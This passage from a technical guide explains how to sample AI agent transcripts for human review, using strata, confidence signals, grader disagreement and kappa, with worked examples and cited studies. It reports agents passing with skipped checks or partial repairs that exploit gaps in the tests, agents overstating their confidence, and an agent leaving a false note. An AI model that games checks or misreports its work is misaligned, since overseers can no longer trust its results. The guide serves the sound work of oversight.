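| Incomplete change | 41 | A partial repair passed because the tests had gaps |
| Minimal and unverified | 19 | The run was short and the agent never checked its change |
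| Unusual but valid | 15 | The agent solved the problem in a different way |
| Excessive exploration | 5 | The run was very long and unfocused |

The 15 unusual but valid runs are arguably false alarms, and excluding them lowers the share from 10.7% to 9.4%. People checked the labels for individual steps, but a formula assigned the scores and the types. All the runs used the same agent software, OpenHands. The 10.7% is therefore a rough indication of how often agents get good results with bad methods in one setting.

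Whether a Lucky Pass counts as a failure depends on the team's definition. If the retailer's agent issues a refund without looking up the order, a reviewer might well fail the run even if the amount happens to be right, because the next amount could be wrong. The incomplete changes are more serious because a partial repair may leave part of the original problem in place.

These results are a good reason not to oversample only long runs. At least 19 of the 122 Lucky Passes were short because the agent had skipped the checking. A useful stratum for such cases would contain runs in which the agent changed something without looking it up first or checking it afterwards. The retailer can identify these runs from the order of the tool calls, regardless of length.

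### Paying for longer reading

Under the allocation rule for unequal review times, a stratum's sampling rate is proportional to S_h / √c_h, where c_h is the time one review takes. If a long run takes 30 minutes to read and a short one takes 5, the long run's rate is divided by

√(30/5) = √6 ≈ 2.4,

other things equal. Other things are rarely equal, because long runs often fail more, which raises S_h. When failures are rare, S_h is close to √p_h, and the sampling rate is roughly proportional to

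√(p_h / c_h).

The fraction p_h / c_h is the number of failures a reviewer finds per unit of reading time. Long runs should get a higher sampling rate than short ones only if reviewers find more failures per hour of reading them. If a long run takes 30 minutes to read and a short one takes 5, long runs must fail about six times as often to justify the same rate.

Suppose another company has 10,000 runs a week and the same overall failure rate as the retailer. Of these runs, 2,000 are long and fail 8% of the time, and 8,000 are short and fail 2% of the time. Reviewers have 67 hours, enough to review 400 randomly chosen runs.

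| Plan | Long runs reviewed | Short runs reviewed | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple random | About 80 | About 320 | 0.88 points |
| Neyman, ignoring reading time | 99 | 205 | 0.95 points |
| Neyman, adjusted for reading time | 72 | 366 | 0.87 points |

Long runs fail four times as often as short ones, but the best plan samples them at a slightly lower rate because they take longer to read. Reviewers find an average of 0.16 failures per hour in long runs and 0.24 in short runs. A team that allocated its sample by failure rate and ignored reading time would do worse than with a simple random sample. Even the best plan is barely better than a simple random sample, so length alone is a weak basis for strata here.

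Searching for specific patterns of tool use can work much better. When the retailer's team searched for repeated exchanges on the same order, 24 of the 40 matches it reviewed were failures. At 20 minutes per match, the team found 1.8 failures per hour of reading.

The team may still have good reasons to read more of the long runs. Errors in them may do more harm, in which case the loss L_h belongs in the formula, or developers may want to understand why the agent struggles with hard requests. The team should time a few reviews in each stratum before it decides.

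### Reading part of a long run

If a transcript is too long to read in full, a team can sample steps from it. The sampling then has two stages, first runs and then steps, and a step's inclusion probability is the product of the probabilities at each stage. If a run has a one-in-five chance of selection and reviewers read a random tenth of its steps, each step has an inclusion probability of 0.2 × 0.1 = 2% and a weight of 1/0.02 = 50. The weighted results estimate how many steps were bad in the whole week.

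Reviewing a sample of steps doesn't show how many runs failed. Suppose every failed run contains exactly one bad step. Reviewers who read a tenth of the steps will see that step in only one failed run out of ten. If they pass the other runs, the measured failure rate will be a tenth of the true one. A bad step also doesn't prove that the run failed. In the study by Zhao and colleagues, 71% of successful runs recovered from at least one error.

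Many errors are also hard to recognise in isolation. In one run that Zhao and colleagues describe, the agent had to build a website inside a project folder. At step 2, its command to enter the folder failed without an error message. The agent assumed it had worked and created the pages in the wrong place. Nothing looked wrong until step 23, when a command to save the work reported that there was no project there. A reviewer who saw only steps 7 to 22 would see an agent competently writing web pages. If each step had a one-in-four chance of selection, a reviewer would see both steps 2 and 23 only about 6% of the time.

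*Beyond Final Answers*, a study of industrial agents, sorts unsupported claims and actions by how much context a reviewer needs to spot them. A reviewer can spot a claim that contradicts the data by reading a single step, but needs the earlier steps to spot a reference to a result that never existed. Spotting a skipped or invented step in a required procedure takes knowledge of the procedure, and such errors made up 38.5% of the failures the study identified. The premature keyboard exchange in the Rossi run is a similar case. The customer had confirmed it and the tool accepted it, so the step looks correct to anyone who hasn't read both the opening message and the shop's rule about exchanges.

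A better plan is to read some parts of every selected run and sample the rest:

- **Always read the context.** Reviewers need the original request, the rules the agent had to follow and the final state.
- **Always read the opening.** In failed runs, Zhao and colleagues found that the error that decided the outcome came at step 7 in the median case, while the median failed run had 27 steps. The first visible sign of trouble typically came around step 16.
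- **Always read errors and changes to data.** Each of these steps has a weight of 1 within its run.
- **Sample the remainder in blocks.** Ten consecutive steps take about as long to read as ten scattered ones and are easier to follow.

The shortened reading still misses some errors, since half of the decisive ones came after step 7. A team can measure how many it misses by reading some of the long runs in full and comparing the verdicts. If it misses many failures, the team should read fewer long runs, but in full.

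### Several runs of one task

A team may have several runs of the same task because it runs each test task five times, or because a customer retries a failed request. These runs form a cluster, so they provide less information than the same number of unrelated runs.

The reason lies in how variances add up. Suppose a team reviews m runs of one task, each verdict has variance σ², and any two verdicts have a correlation of ρ. The variance of their sum contains m terms of σ² and m(m − 1) terms of ρσ², one for each ordered pair. Dividing by m² gives the variance of the average:

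(σ²/m) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ].

The first factor is the variance for independent runs, and the factor in square brackets adjusts it for cluster sampling. This adjustment is called the *design effect*, and dividing the number of reviews by it gives the *effective sample size*. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) calculates that with 25 runs per task and a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 3.4, so the effective sample size is only about 29% of the number of reviews.

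For repeated runs of an agent, the correlation may be far higher than 0.1. In *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025) had two models answer each question in GAIA, a test of reasoning and tool use, 64 times. The correlation ranged from 0.30 to 0.77, depending on the model and the level of difficulty. If the retailer's 400 reviews covered 80 tasks with five runs each, the effective sample would be about 182 at the lowest correlation and about 98 at the highest. These correlations come from tests that the models often failed, so the retailer should estimate its own.

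*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) shows the same dependence more simply. The study ran coding agents ten times on each of 500 tasks. One agent solved 34.4% of tasks on a single attempt. If its attempts had been independent, with the same chance of success on every task, it would have solved about 0.5% of tasks five times out of five. It solved 15.5%, because tasks were consistently easy or hard for it.

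More repetitions can't overcome this, because the effective number of runs from one task approaches but never exceeds 1/ρ as m grows. At a correlation of 0.5, 1,000 runs of the same task are worth less than two independent ones. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) shows the same limit for language models that rate an item repeatedly, with ten ratings worth between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ones.

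When the number of reviews is fixed, a team should therefore cover as many tasks as possible. Mustahsan and colleagues write the variance for n tasks with T runs each as

σ_b²/n + σ_w²/(nT),

where σ_b² is the variance between tasks and σ_w² the variance between runs of the same task. With nT fixed, the second term doesn't change, and the first falls as n rises. In their example of 400 runs, 100 tasks with four runs each give a standard error 68% lower than ten tasks with 40 runs each. Repeated runs are more useful for finding causes. A successful and a failed run of the same task, read side by side, have the same difficulty, so the reviewer can concentrate on what the agent did differently.

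The design effect comes from choosing several runs of a task together. If the retailer draws individual runs at random from its log, the ordinary standard error for that week's failure rate is correct, even if some customers tried three times. But to predict how the agent will handle new requests, the team has to allow for the repetition, because one awkward request can account for many of the week's failures.

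Clustering also weakens the conclusion from a clean sample, because a sample that covers few tasks can easily miss every failure if failures are concentrated in a few tasks. By the rule of three, 400 clean independent reviews put the upper limit on the failure rate at 0.75%. If those reviews were 25 runs each of 16 tasks, with a within-task correlation of 0.1, the effective sample would be about 118 and the limit roughly 2.5%.

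## Low confidence: useful for finding errors, unsafe as the only filter

Besides message counts and tool errors, a team can look for signs that an agent was unsure, since unsure agents tend to fail more often. But agents also fail when they seem sure. Confident runs usually outnumber doubtful ones, so even a low failure rate among them can account for half of all failures.

### Four signals that people call confidence

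A language model writes one token at a time and computes a probability for each possible next token. A high *token probability* means that the wording was predictable, not that the statement is true. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) points out that "Paris" and "It's Paris" are the same answer in different words. When a model splits its probability between them, each wording gets a lower probability, so the model's confidence in the answer looks lower than it is.

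*Stated confidence* is the number a model gives when asked how likely a run is to succeed. *Agreement* is how often the agent makes the same choice when repeatedly given the same situation. A *close call* is a grader's statement that its verdict could have gone the other way, like the one Transluce's grader recorded for coding sessions. It reflects the grader's doubt about how to judge the transcript, and the agent may have had no doubt.

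| Signal | What it measures | Can a team get it for a finished run? |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | How predictable the agent's wording was | Only if the provider returned them and the team logged them |
| Stated confidence | The model's guess at its chance of success | Yes, by having a model read the transcript and give a number |
| Agreement | How much the agent's choices vary | Yes, at extra cost, by asking again from the logged context without carrying out the new actions |
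| Close call | How doubtful a grader is about its verdict | Yes, for any transcript the grader can read |

A team that runs an open model on its own computers can also read the model's internal activations. In *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?*, Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla (2026) tested three small models on command-line, database and Python tasks and found that internal activations predicted success better than surface signals did. A retailer that rents its model from a provider usually can't see these activations.

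Agreement across repeats can miss errors, because an agent that has misunderstood a rule may misunderstand it every time. In the Rossi run, ten repeats of the same step might all have exchanged the keyboard first, which would have looked like high confidence.

Some of these signals give a confidence for each step, but the retailer reviews whole runs. Multiplying the steps' confidences to score a run assumes that the steps succeed or fail independently. Lin and colleagues give a counterexample in which one coin flip decides both steps of a run, and each step succeeds half the time. A confidence of 50% is right for each step, so the product is 25%. But the run succeeds 50% of the time if both steps need heads, and never if one needs heads and the other tails. The product also falls with every added step. At 98% per step, a 10-step run scores 82% and a 40-step run scores 45%, so sorting runs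 by the product mostly sorts them by length.

### Calibration and ranking

Confidence is *calibrated* if it matches the success rate, so that 80% of runs with a confidence of 80% succeed. It *ranks* well if failed runs tend to get lower confidence than successful ones. The usual measure of ranking is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen successful run has higher confidence than a randomly chosen failed one. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1.

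A confidence signal can be well calibrated without distinguishing failures from successes, or the reverse. If the retailer's agent reported 96.8% confidence on every run, its confidence would be perfectly calibrated, because 96.8% of runs succeed, but nobody could use it to find a failure. If the agent reported 99% on every success and 98% on every failure, its confidence would be badly calibrated, but the team could use it to pick out all 320 failures.

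Sampling mainly needs confidence scores to rank runs well by their risk of failure. The team uses the scores only to sort runs into strata, such as the least confident tenth and the rest. It then measures the failure rate in each stratum through review. A correction that turns every 99% into 90% without changing the order of the runs doesn't change the strata. Calibrated scores would help the team estimate S_h for the allocation, but it can also do that from last month's reviews.

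In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had agents attempt 100 difficult software tasks, then asked a second copy of the same model to inspect each finished change and estimate the chance that it was right. With GPT-5.2 Codex, the estimates averaged 73%, but only 35% of the changes worked. A standard statistical correction reduced the average gap between confidence and success to one percentage point, but it kept the changes in the same order of confidence, so the AUROC was still only 0.58.

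Better calibration doesn't guarantee better ranking. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues asked 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, to rate their confidence after each task. Calibration improved noticeably in the recent models. Ranking generally improved on the customer-service tasks of τ-bench, but not on the general-assistant tasks of GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse.

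### What a low-confidence filter misses

Suppose another company's agent completes 10,000 runs a week. A confidence signal marks 1,000 of them as low-confidence. Of those, 15% fail, compared with 1.5% of the other 9,000.

Low confidence is a good signal of failure. Low-confidence runs fail ten times as often as the rest, and the AUROC is about 0.72 (counting ties as half). But the high-confidence group still contains 135 of the 285 failures, so a team that reads only the low-confidence runs misses 47% of failures. If the team assumes that the high-confidence runs all succeeded, it reports a failure rate of 1.5% when the true rate is 2.85%.

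With 400 reviews, Neyman allocation depends on these products:

- Low confidence: W_h S_h = 0.1 × √(0.15 × 0.85) ≈ 0.036
- High confidence: W_h S_h = 0.9 × √(0.015 × 0.985) ≈ 0.109

The low-confidence group therefore gets about a quarter of the reviews.

| Plan | Low-confidence reviews | High-confidence reviews | Average failures found | Standard error of the overall rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple random | About 40 | About 360 | 11 | 0.83 points |
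| Neyman | 98 | 302 | 19 | 0.73 points |
| Mostly low-confidence | 300 | 100 | 46 | 1.11 points |
| Only low-confidence | 400 | 0 | 60 | No valid estimate |

The low-confidence group contains more than half of the failures but gets only a quarter of the sample. Because the high-confidence group is nine times as large, each low-confidence run is still about three times as likely to be drawn as a high-confidence one.

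Even for a team that is only collecting failures to study, the last plan finds just the kinds that go with doubt.

### How well confidence predicts failed runs

Stated confidence is the easiest signal to collect, but it is often a poor one on agent tasks. The other two models in Kaddour and colleagues' study did no better than GPT-5.2 Codex. Gemini 3 Pro predicted a 77% success rate for its changes, but only 22% worked, and its AUROC was 0.51. Claude Opus 4.5 predicted 61%, but only 27% worked, and its AUROC was 0.55. Across all the models and prompts, 62% of the success estimates for failed changes were 70% or higher.

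All three models ranked tasks slightly better when they had read only the task and the existing code, not the proposed change. One possible reason is that reading a plausible-looking change raises a model's confidence. On one task, a model estimated a 45% chance of success before reading the change, on the grounds that a certain setting was unlikely to be found without outside documentation. Its estimate after reading the change was 82%, but the change failed. Telling the model to look for bugs, rather than to check whether the change was correct, raised the AUROC from 0.55 to 0.64 for Claude and from 0.51 to 0.57 for Gemini, but not for GPT, and it more than doubled the cost. With 100 tasks, none of these differences is statistically significant.

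Other studies mostly agree. Barkan (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, found that every model tested was overconfident, though most ranked tasks better than chance. Newer and larger models were generally no better at ranking, except among Claude models. Lin and colleagues tested four models on tasks of up to 50 steps and found that stated confidence didn't consistently beat a baseline that used only the step number. The team can get the step count from its log, so confidence is worth collecting only if it adds information beyond that.

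One explanation for these weak results is that an agent may be unsure only briefly, which hardly changes the average over a long conversation. *TRACER* (Tayebati, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) therefore bases its score on the worst moments. At each step, it measures how surprising the model's content words were, how closely a message repeats an earlier one, how poorly a tool's result matches the call, and how poorly the customer's reply matches the agent's message. The step's risk is the largest of these measures after weighting. The run's score combines the average risk of its riskiest steps with the risk of the single riskiest step.

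If a 20-step run has a risk of 0.1 at 19 steps and 0.9 at the other, its average risk is 0.14. Ranking by average risk puts this run behind one with a risk of 0.2 at every step in the review queue, while TRACER puts it ahead.

Tayebati and colleagues tested TRACER on 279 tasks from τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench in which the simulated customer sometimes uses tools too. They covered nine combinations of three models and three subjects (airline, retail and telecom). TRACER's AUROC ranged from 0.67 to 0.81 and was the best in all nine. Stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.29 to 0.68 and did worse than chance in four.

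The results support the score as a whole more strongly than the idea of brief spikes. The researchers also tried other ways of merging the same measurements, such as adding them up, and the best alternative came within 0.015 of TRACER in seven of the nine combinations. Much of the gain probably comes from measuring repetition and mismatches at all. Those measurements need only the transcript, so a team without token probabilities can still use most of the score. The models tested, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4.1 mini, are well behind current ones.

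The score would probably miss the decisive error in the Rossi run because the keyboard exchange looked normal at the time. The later error message might raise the score, but only because Rossi still wanted the thermostat.

In *Monitoring Web Agents Without Internal Signals*, Pan, Shen and colleagues (2026) asked more directly whether a team needs to see inside the model. They collected 2,183 runs of five models carrying out tasks on websites and tried to predict at each step whether the run had already gone wrong. One predictor used 31 simple measures from the log, such as repeated actions, loops and errors. For another, they asked the agent ten times at every step what it intended, what it would do and what it expected to happen, and used the agreement among its answers.

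| Signal | AUROC across models and benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.54–0.69 |
| Measures from the log | 0.68–0.85 |
| Agreement | 0.62–0.79 |
| Best method using token probabilities | 0.63–0.86, unavailable for Claude |

In the eight comparisons where token probabilities were available, the log measures and the internal method each had the higher AUROC four times. A retailer that can't see token probabilities therefore loses little. Agreement takes much more computation than counting and generally did worse, though it sometimes detects a different symptom. For example, one agent had to set a date in January 2030 and kept clicking "Previous Month". The log measures responded most strongly to the repeated click. The agreement measure jumped two steps later, when the agent had closed the calendar by mistake and its ten answers named seven different things to click on next.

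With the alarm set to stop no more than 20% of successful runs, even the best predictors caught only about 44% of failed runs after they had gone wrong and before they ended. Sorting finished runs is easier because the whole transcript is available. Most of the training labels came from a language model, which placed the decisive error within one step of the human label in 80% of the runs that people checked.

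### Confident graders and easy ratings

A grader's confidence concerns a narrower question and can rank its errors better. Li, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *JEV-as-a-Judge*, tested graders that had to choose the better of two answers and give a probability for each choice. The AUROC for telling GPT-6 Astra's correct verdicts from its errors was about 0.9 on two benchmarks, RewardBench and JudgeBench. Many of the errors were still confident ones:

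| Grader | Share of errors made at 90% confidence or more, RewardBench | Same, JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|
| JEV, which returns only probabilities | 21% | 12% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 41% | 25% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 53% | 68% |

Confident verdicts were still usually right. On JudgeBench, GPT-6 Astra erred in 2% of its confident verdicts and JEV in 6.5%. As in the invented example, a large group with a low error rate can account for a large share of all errors.

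Confidence was less useful where a wrong answer looked good. JEV's confident verdicts were wrong 1.5% of the time when the better answer was more elaborate, but 7.9% of the time when the worse answer was more elaborate. On general prose with no reference text, three graders agreed with human labels only 54% to 56% of the time, while their average confidence was between 91% and 96%. *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (2026) describes a similar problem in judging search results. Token probabilities were barely higher for correct "relevant" labels than for wrong ones, and sometimes lower.

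Adding more graders may not expose errors made with high confidence. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), one grader was confidently wrong in 84 cases, and the median verdict of three other models matched its wrong answer in 73 of them.

Graders can also rate how hard an item is to judge. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* tested this with seven open models of up to 32 billion parameters. Each model decided ten times whether an answer matched a reference and rated the difficulty of the decision from 1 to 5. The correlation between an item's average rating and the share of verdicts that contradicted the human label was only 0.18 to 0.31, depending on the model.

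For six of the seven models, the error rate rose with each level of rated difficulty. But the models rated almost everything as easy. One put all 250 items in the lowest two levels, and another put 181 of 244 in the lowest. A stratum of "difficult" items would therefore be small, and many errors would be among the "easy" ones. Asking for a rating also changed the verdicts. For the two smallest models, the number of positive verdicts out of ten changed by more than two for about one item in five, compared with at most one in 50 for the two largest.

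### Would better calibration make the high-confidence sample unnecessary?

If the agent's confidence were perfectly calibrated, a team could estimate the failure rate without reading any runs. In the invented example, the agent would report 85% confidence on the low-confidence runs and 98.5% on the others, and the average chance of failure across all runs would be 2.85%, the correct rate. Why, then, should people still read runs the agent rated as safe?

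One reason is that calibration gives the number of failures but doesn't identify them. The 135 failures among the confident runs would still be there, and the team wouldn't know what caused them or how much harm they did.

The team can also confirm the 98.5% figure only by reviewing a random sample of the high-confidence runs. This takes about as many reviews as estimating their failure rate, because it is the same calculation. If reviewers find five failures in a sample of 302, the 95% Wilson interval for the failure rate is 0.7% to 3.8%, or about 60 to 340 failures across all high-confidence runs. Estimators that combine a grader's scores with human reviews depend on such checks too.

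Confidence can also be right on average but badly wrong for some cases. Suppose 300 of the 9,000 confident runs are warranty claims and 20% of them fail, while only 75 of the other 8,700 do. The total is still 135 failures, so 98.5% looks perfectly calibrated even though it is far too high for warranty claims. Lin and colleagues found that pooling all the stages of their agents' runs hid overconfidence that appeared only in the late stages.

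Retraining a model can also undo its calibration. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, trained a small model to state confidence that matched the outcomes of recorded runs in three simulated environments. The AUROC of its stated confidence rose from near chance to between 0.68 and 0.85. Before the training, token probabilities had predicted success better than stated confidence did. Afterwards, their AUROC fell to 0.40 in a set of text games and 0.43 in a simulated shop, because the model had become most certain of its wording on the steps that failed. In those two environments, a team that had built its strata on token probabilities would have found more failures among the "confident" runs after the update.

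New kinds of request can also make a correction less reliable. Li and colleagues fitted a standard correction to small labelled samples from three benchmarks and tested it on fresh items. It improved the probabilities on one benchmark and made them worse on the other two.

A team that reads only low-confidence runs cannot notice such changes. If an update doubled the failure rate among high-confidence runs from 1.5% to 3%, the overall rate would rise from 2.85% to 4.2%, but the low-confidence reviews would look the same as before. If the team also reviewed 302 high-confidence runs a week, it would expect nine failures a week instead of four or five, a difference that could still be due to chance in a single week. Over four weeks it would expect 36 instead of 18, and chance would rarely produce a difference that large.

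The team should check the verdict before blaming the agent for a confident failure. Rabanser and colleagues left out 24 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench because earlier researchers had found errors in them, such as wrong answer keys. Calibration was markedly better on the remaining tasks, since an agent that is sure of a correct answer looks overconfident when the key is wrong. In the invented example, one mistaken "fail" among the confident runs would add about 30 failures to the weekly estimate. The team should also recheck some of the passes, because correcting only the failures would make the estimate too low.

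## Reviewer disagreement: a criterion that needs a first reading

When two people or graders judge the same run differently, at least one verdict is wrong or the standard is unclear, so disputed runs are an obvious place to look for failures and bad verdicts. But sorting runs by disagreement requires two verdicts on each run, while a team can sort by risk or length as soon as the log is complete.

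### Who disagrees with whom

Disagreement between two model graders is cheap to measure. *OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) compared people with model graders on runs by agents that operate computers and phones. GPT-5.5 judged all 1,019 runs for about $45, while the human labelling took about 800 hours. A team can therefore have two model graders judge a whole week of runs and use their disagreements to decide which runs people read.

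Disagreement between two people is better evidence about the standard itself, but finding it requires two full reviews of each run. Few teams can do that for more than a small sample.

A team can find disagreements between a person and a grader only in runs that a person has already read. Disagreement therefore can't help the team choose its first reviews, but it can show which verdicts are worth rechecking.

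### Sampling in two phases

In *two-phase sampling*, a team collects a cheap measurement on many runs and uses it to choose which ones get an expensive measurement. With two graders, the procedure looks like this:

1. Both graders judge every run separately, using the same instructions.
2. The team freezes their verdicts and sorts the runs into three strata: both pass, both fail and split.
3. A computer draws runs at random from each stratum, at rates the team has chosen.
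4. Reviewers read the selected runs in mixed order, without seeing the graders' verdicts.
5. The team weights the reviewers' verdicts by stratum.

Reviewers shouldn't know which runs are disputed, because they may look harder for a failure in those. They shouldn't see a grader's verdict either. Spurthi Tallam, a software engineer, describes a relevant experiment in an opinion piece for the Hindustan Times. Seeing a model's suggested label made people more confident and pulled their choices towards the suggestion, but didn't make them faster.

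People can also give the first judgements. Suppose the team reviews one in 20 of the retailer's runs with a warning sign, then has a second person read one in ten of those on which the first reviewer and a grader agree. Each run in this second sample has a weight of 1/(0.05 × 0.1) = 200.

### An example with 1,000 runs

Suppose two graders judge 1,000 runs at another company. They both pass 860, both fail 40, and disagree on the other 100. Reviewers then read all 100 disagreements and a sample of the rest.

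| Graders' verdicts | Runs | Reviewed | Weight | Failures found | Failures represented |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split | 100 | 100 | 1 | 45 | 45 |
| Both pass | 860 | 40 | 21.5 | 2 | 43 |
| Both fail | 40 | 20 | 2 | 18 | 36 |
| Total | 1,000 | 160 | | 65 | 124 |

The estimate is 124 failures, or 12.4%. A team that read only the splits and accepted the graders' verdict wherever they agreed would have counted 45 + 40 = 85 failures and reported 8.5%. That count leaves out an estimated 43 failures that both graders passed, about a third of the total, and includes four good runs that both graders failed.

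The 12.4% estimate has a standard error of 2.9 percentage points, or 29 runs. The splits add nothing to this error because the team read every one, and the joint fails alone would give a standard error of about two runs. Over 99% of the variance comes from the joint passes, where 40 reviews represent 860 runs. Two failures in those 40 reviews give an exact 95% interval of 0.6% to 16.9%, so the graders may have jointly passed between about 5 and about 146 failing runs.

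Reading every split is a poor way to estimate the failure rate. The next table compares three ways to use 160 reviews, taking the rates that reviewers found as the true ones and including the finite-population correction.

| Plan | Splits | Joint passes | Joint fails | Average failures found | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple random | About 16 | About 138 | About 6 | 20 | 2.4 points |
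| Every split | 100 | 40 | 20 | 65 | 2.9 points |
| Neyman | 32 | 120 | 8 | 28 | 1.8 points |

A team that reads every disputed run gets a less precise estimate of the failure rate than one that ignores the graders and picks 160 runs at random. Neyman allocation using the same graders' verdicts gives an estimate as precise as one from about 250 random reviews. Reading every disputed run still makes sense if the team needs a final verdict on each or wants examples of failures.

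Grading more runs wouldn't help much either. If the 1,000 runs were a random sample from 10,000, the first phase would add sampling error, but the standard error would rise only from 2.9 to 3.1 points. Most of the uncertainty would still come from the 40 joint passes that people read.

Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, reaches a similar rule for a single grader, that people should review more of the kinds of outputs whose human ratings the grader predicts poorly. In one example, a grader explains 80% of the variation in human ratings for one half of 1,000 outputs and 30% for the other half. If a team also uses the grader's scores on unread outputs in its estimate, it needs 94 human reviews, 33 in the easy half and 61 in the hard half, to match the precision of 200 human ratings alone. A plan that divides the reviews badly between the halves needs 195. However,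 reviewing both halves at the same rate is often nearly as good. In Kim's comparisons, varying the rate saved at most 12.9% of the reviews, and barely 2% when the difference in predictability was moderate.

### Why careful readers disagree

Tallam gives the example of a chatbot that correctly explains who qualifies for a government scheme but leaves out the application deadline. One reviewer passes the answer because the eligibility rules are right. Another fails it because a citizen who relied on it would apply too late. Both read the answer properly, but nobody had told them whether an omission counts as an error.

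Disputes at the retailer could have several causes, and each needs a different response.

| Cause | Example | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Missed evidence | A reviewer overlooks the "couple of exchanges" in Rossi's opening message and passes the run | Point to the passage and correct the verdict |
| Unclear standard | The agent handles an order correctly but leaves a false note for a colleague | Write a rule, then re-judge earlier runs that it affects |
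| Difference of values | The agent suggests three repairs before offering a refund, and some reviewers think the shop should refund at once | Ask whoever is responsible for the refund policy to decide |

To tell the causes apart, both reviewers can name the step that decided their verdict. If they name different steps, one of them has probably missed something. If they name the same step and still disagree, the written standard probably doesn't cover it. Sometimes a reviewer agrees that the agent followed the rule but thinks the rule is bad for customers, and more careful reading won't settle that dispute. Tallam argues that such disputes are business decisions, which outside annotators shouldn't make by vote.

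Graders also disagree by chance. When Sun and colleagues gave a grader the same run again, with some randomness in its output, it changed 6% to 9% of its verdicts. A team can run each grader twice to see how many disagreements are due to chance. These disagreements don't harm the estimate, but reviewers won't learn much about the standard from them.

A new rule changes what counts as a failure, so the team should apply it to every run it has reviewed, not just the disputed ones. In the worked example, each run that the reviewers agreed to pass but that counts as a failure under the new rule adds 21.5 failures to the estimate, while a disputed run that counts as a failure adds one.

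### Settling disputed verdicts

*Adjudication* turns conflicting verdicts into a final one. Sun and colleagues had three annotators independently judge each of 1,128 runs, reading every screenshot and action. All three agreed on 75% of the runs. For the other 282, two senior reviewers examined and discussed each run before deciding, so one annotator who had seen something important could still prevail over two who hadn't. The Signals study settled labels by majority vote, which would always have overruled that annotator.

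The 800 hours, which include a later recheck of the hardest runs, come to about 43 minutes per run. Any two annotators agreed 83.3% of the time. This is consistent with all three agreeing 75% of the time, because when three people split on a yes-or-no verdict, one of the three pairs still agrees (75% + 25%/3 = 83.3%). Comparing studies therefore requires knowing which figure each one reports.

People agree much less when they have to explain a failure. In *LongRCA Bench*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) asked computer science graduate students to trace failed runs averaging 156 steps. For each run, the annotators named the agent or other participant responsible and the step that introduced the decisive error, which typically took 30 to 40 minutes. On the 294 runs with more than one annotation, pairs of annotators agreed on who was responsible 66.1% of the time and on the exact step 40.3%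 of the time. In 38.1% of pairs, the annotators chose steps more than 20 apart.

These figures aren't directly comparable with the 83.3%, since two people who guess will often match on a yes-or-no question but almost never when picking one step out of 156. They are still a reason for caution if a team wants strata such as "failed because of a bad search", because two reviewers may agree that a run failed but file it under different causes.

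Part of the disagreement probably came from missed evidence. In a practice round on 100 other runs, annotators agreed on the exact step only 24.7% of the time. Zhang and colleagues then refined how annotators searched long histories and recorded evidence, but did not change the definition of the decisive step. The two rounds used different runs, so agreement may also have improved because the cases were easier.

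Two experts settled the conflicts. However, 747 of the 1,041 runs in the main round had only one annotation, so no conflict was possible on them. A team that uses human disagreement as a stratum should separate runs without a second annotation from runs where two annotators agreed.

Sun and colleagues also discarded 109 of 1,128 runs for quality problems, and Zhang and colleagues removed 60 of 1,200, some because responsibility for the failure remained ambiguous. This is reasonable for a benchmark, which needs clear answers, but dropping unclear runs from a failure-rate estimate changes the population being measured. Reporting the rate twice is better, once with all unsettled runs counted as passes and once with all of them counted as failures. In the worked example, ten unsettled splits would put the two rates one percentage point apart, while a single unsettled joint pass would put them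 2.15 points apart.

### Kappa, and samples full of disputes

Raw agreement looks high when nearly every run passes. Two reviewers who each failed a random 3% of runs without reading anything would still agree on 0.97² + 0.03² ≈ 94% of them. *Cohen's kappa* adjusts for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Chance agreement is how often two judges would agree if each kept their own overall pass rate but gave verdicts at random. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement equal to chance, and negative for agreement below chance.

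*Beyond Final Answers*, the audit of an industrial multi-agent system, compared one grader with one human reviewer per run. Both looked for hallucinations, which the audit defines broadly enough to include skipped procedures and claims with no support in the data. They agreed that 141 of 224 runs contained one and that 35 didn't, so the observed agreement was 176/224, or 78.6%. The grader flagged 177 runs and the reviewers 153, which gives a chance agreement of

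(177/224 × 153/224) + (47/224 × 71/224) ≈ 60.6%.

Kappa is therefore (78.6 − 60.6)/(100 − 60.6) ≈ 0.46. The paper sometimes calls this agreement between annotators, but the figure can't show whether two people would have agreed. It may also be somewhat too high, because the reviewers' files included the grader's verdict, although reviewers were told to ignore it at first.

The audit also shows how far raw agreement can mislead. For references to results that never existed, the grader and the reviewers agreed on 90.7% of runs, but kappa was only 0.18. In nearly all of those runs, neither had noticed such an error, and both identified one in just three. For skipped or invented procedures, raw agreement was lower, at 80.9%, but kappa was higher, at 0.61.

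Neither statistic describes ordinary runs if the sample is full of disputed ones. Suppose a second person also reads the 160 runs from the worked example:

| Graders' verdicts | Weight | Both reviewers pass | Both reviewers fail | Reviewers differ | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split | 1 | 40 | 30 | 30 | 70% |
| Both pass | 21.5 | 37 | 1 | 2 | 95% |
| Both fail | 2 | 1 | 17 | 2 | 90% |
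| All 160, unweighted | | 78 | 48 | 34 | 79% |
| All 1,000, weighted | | 837.5 | 85.5 | 77 | 92% |

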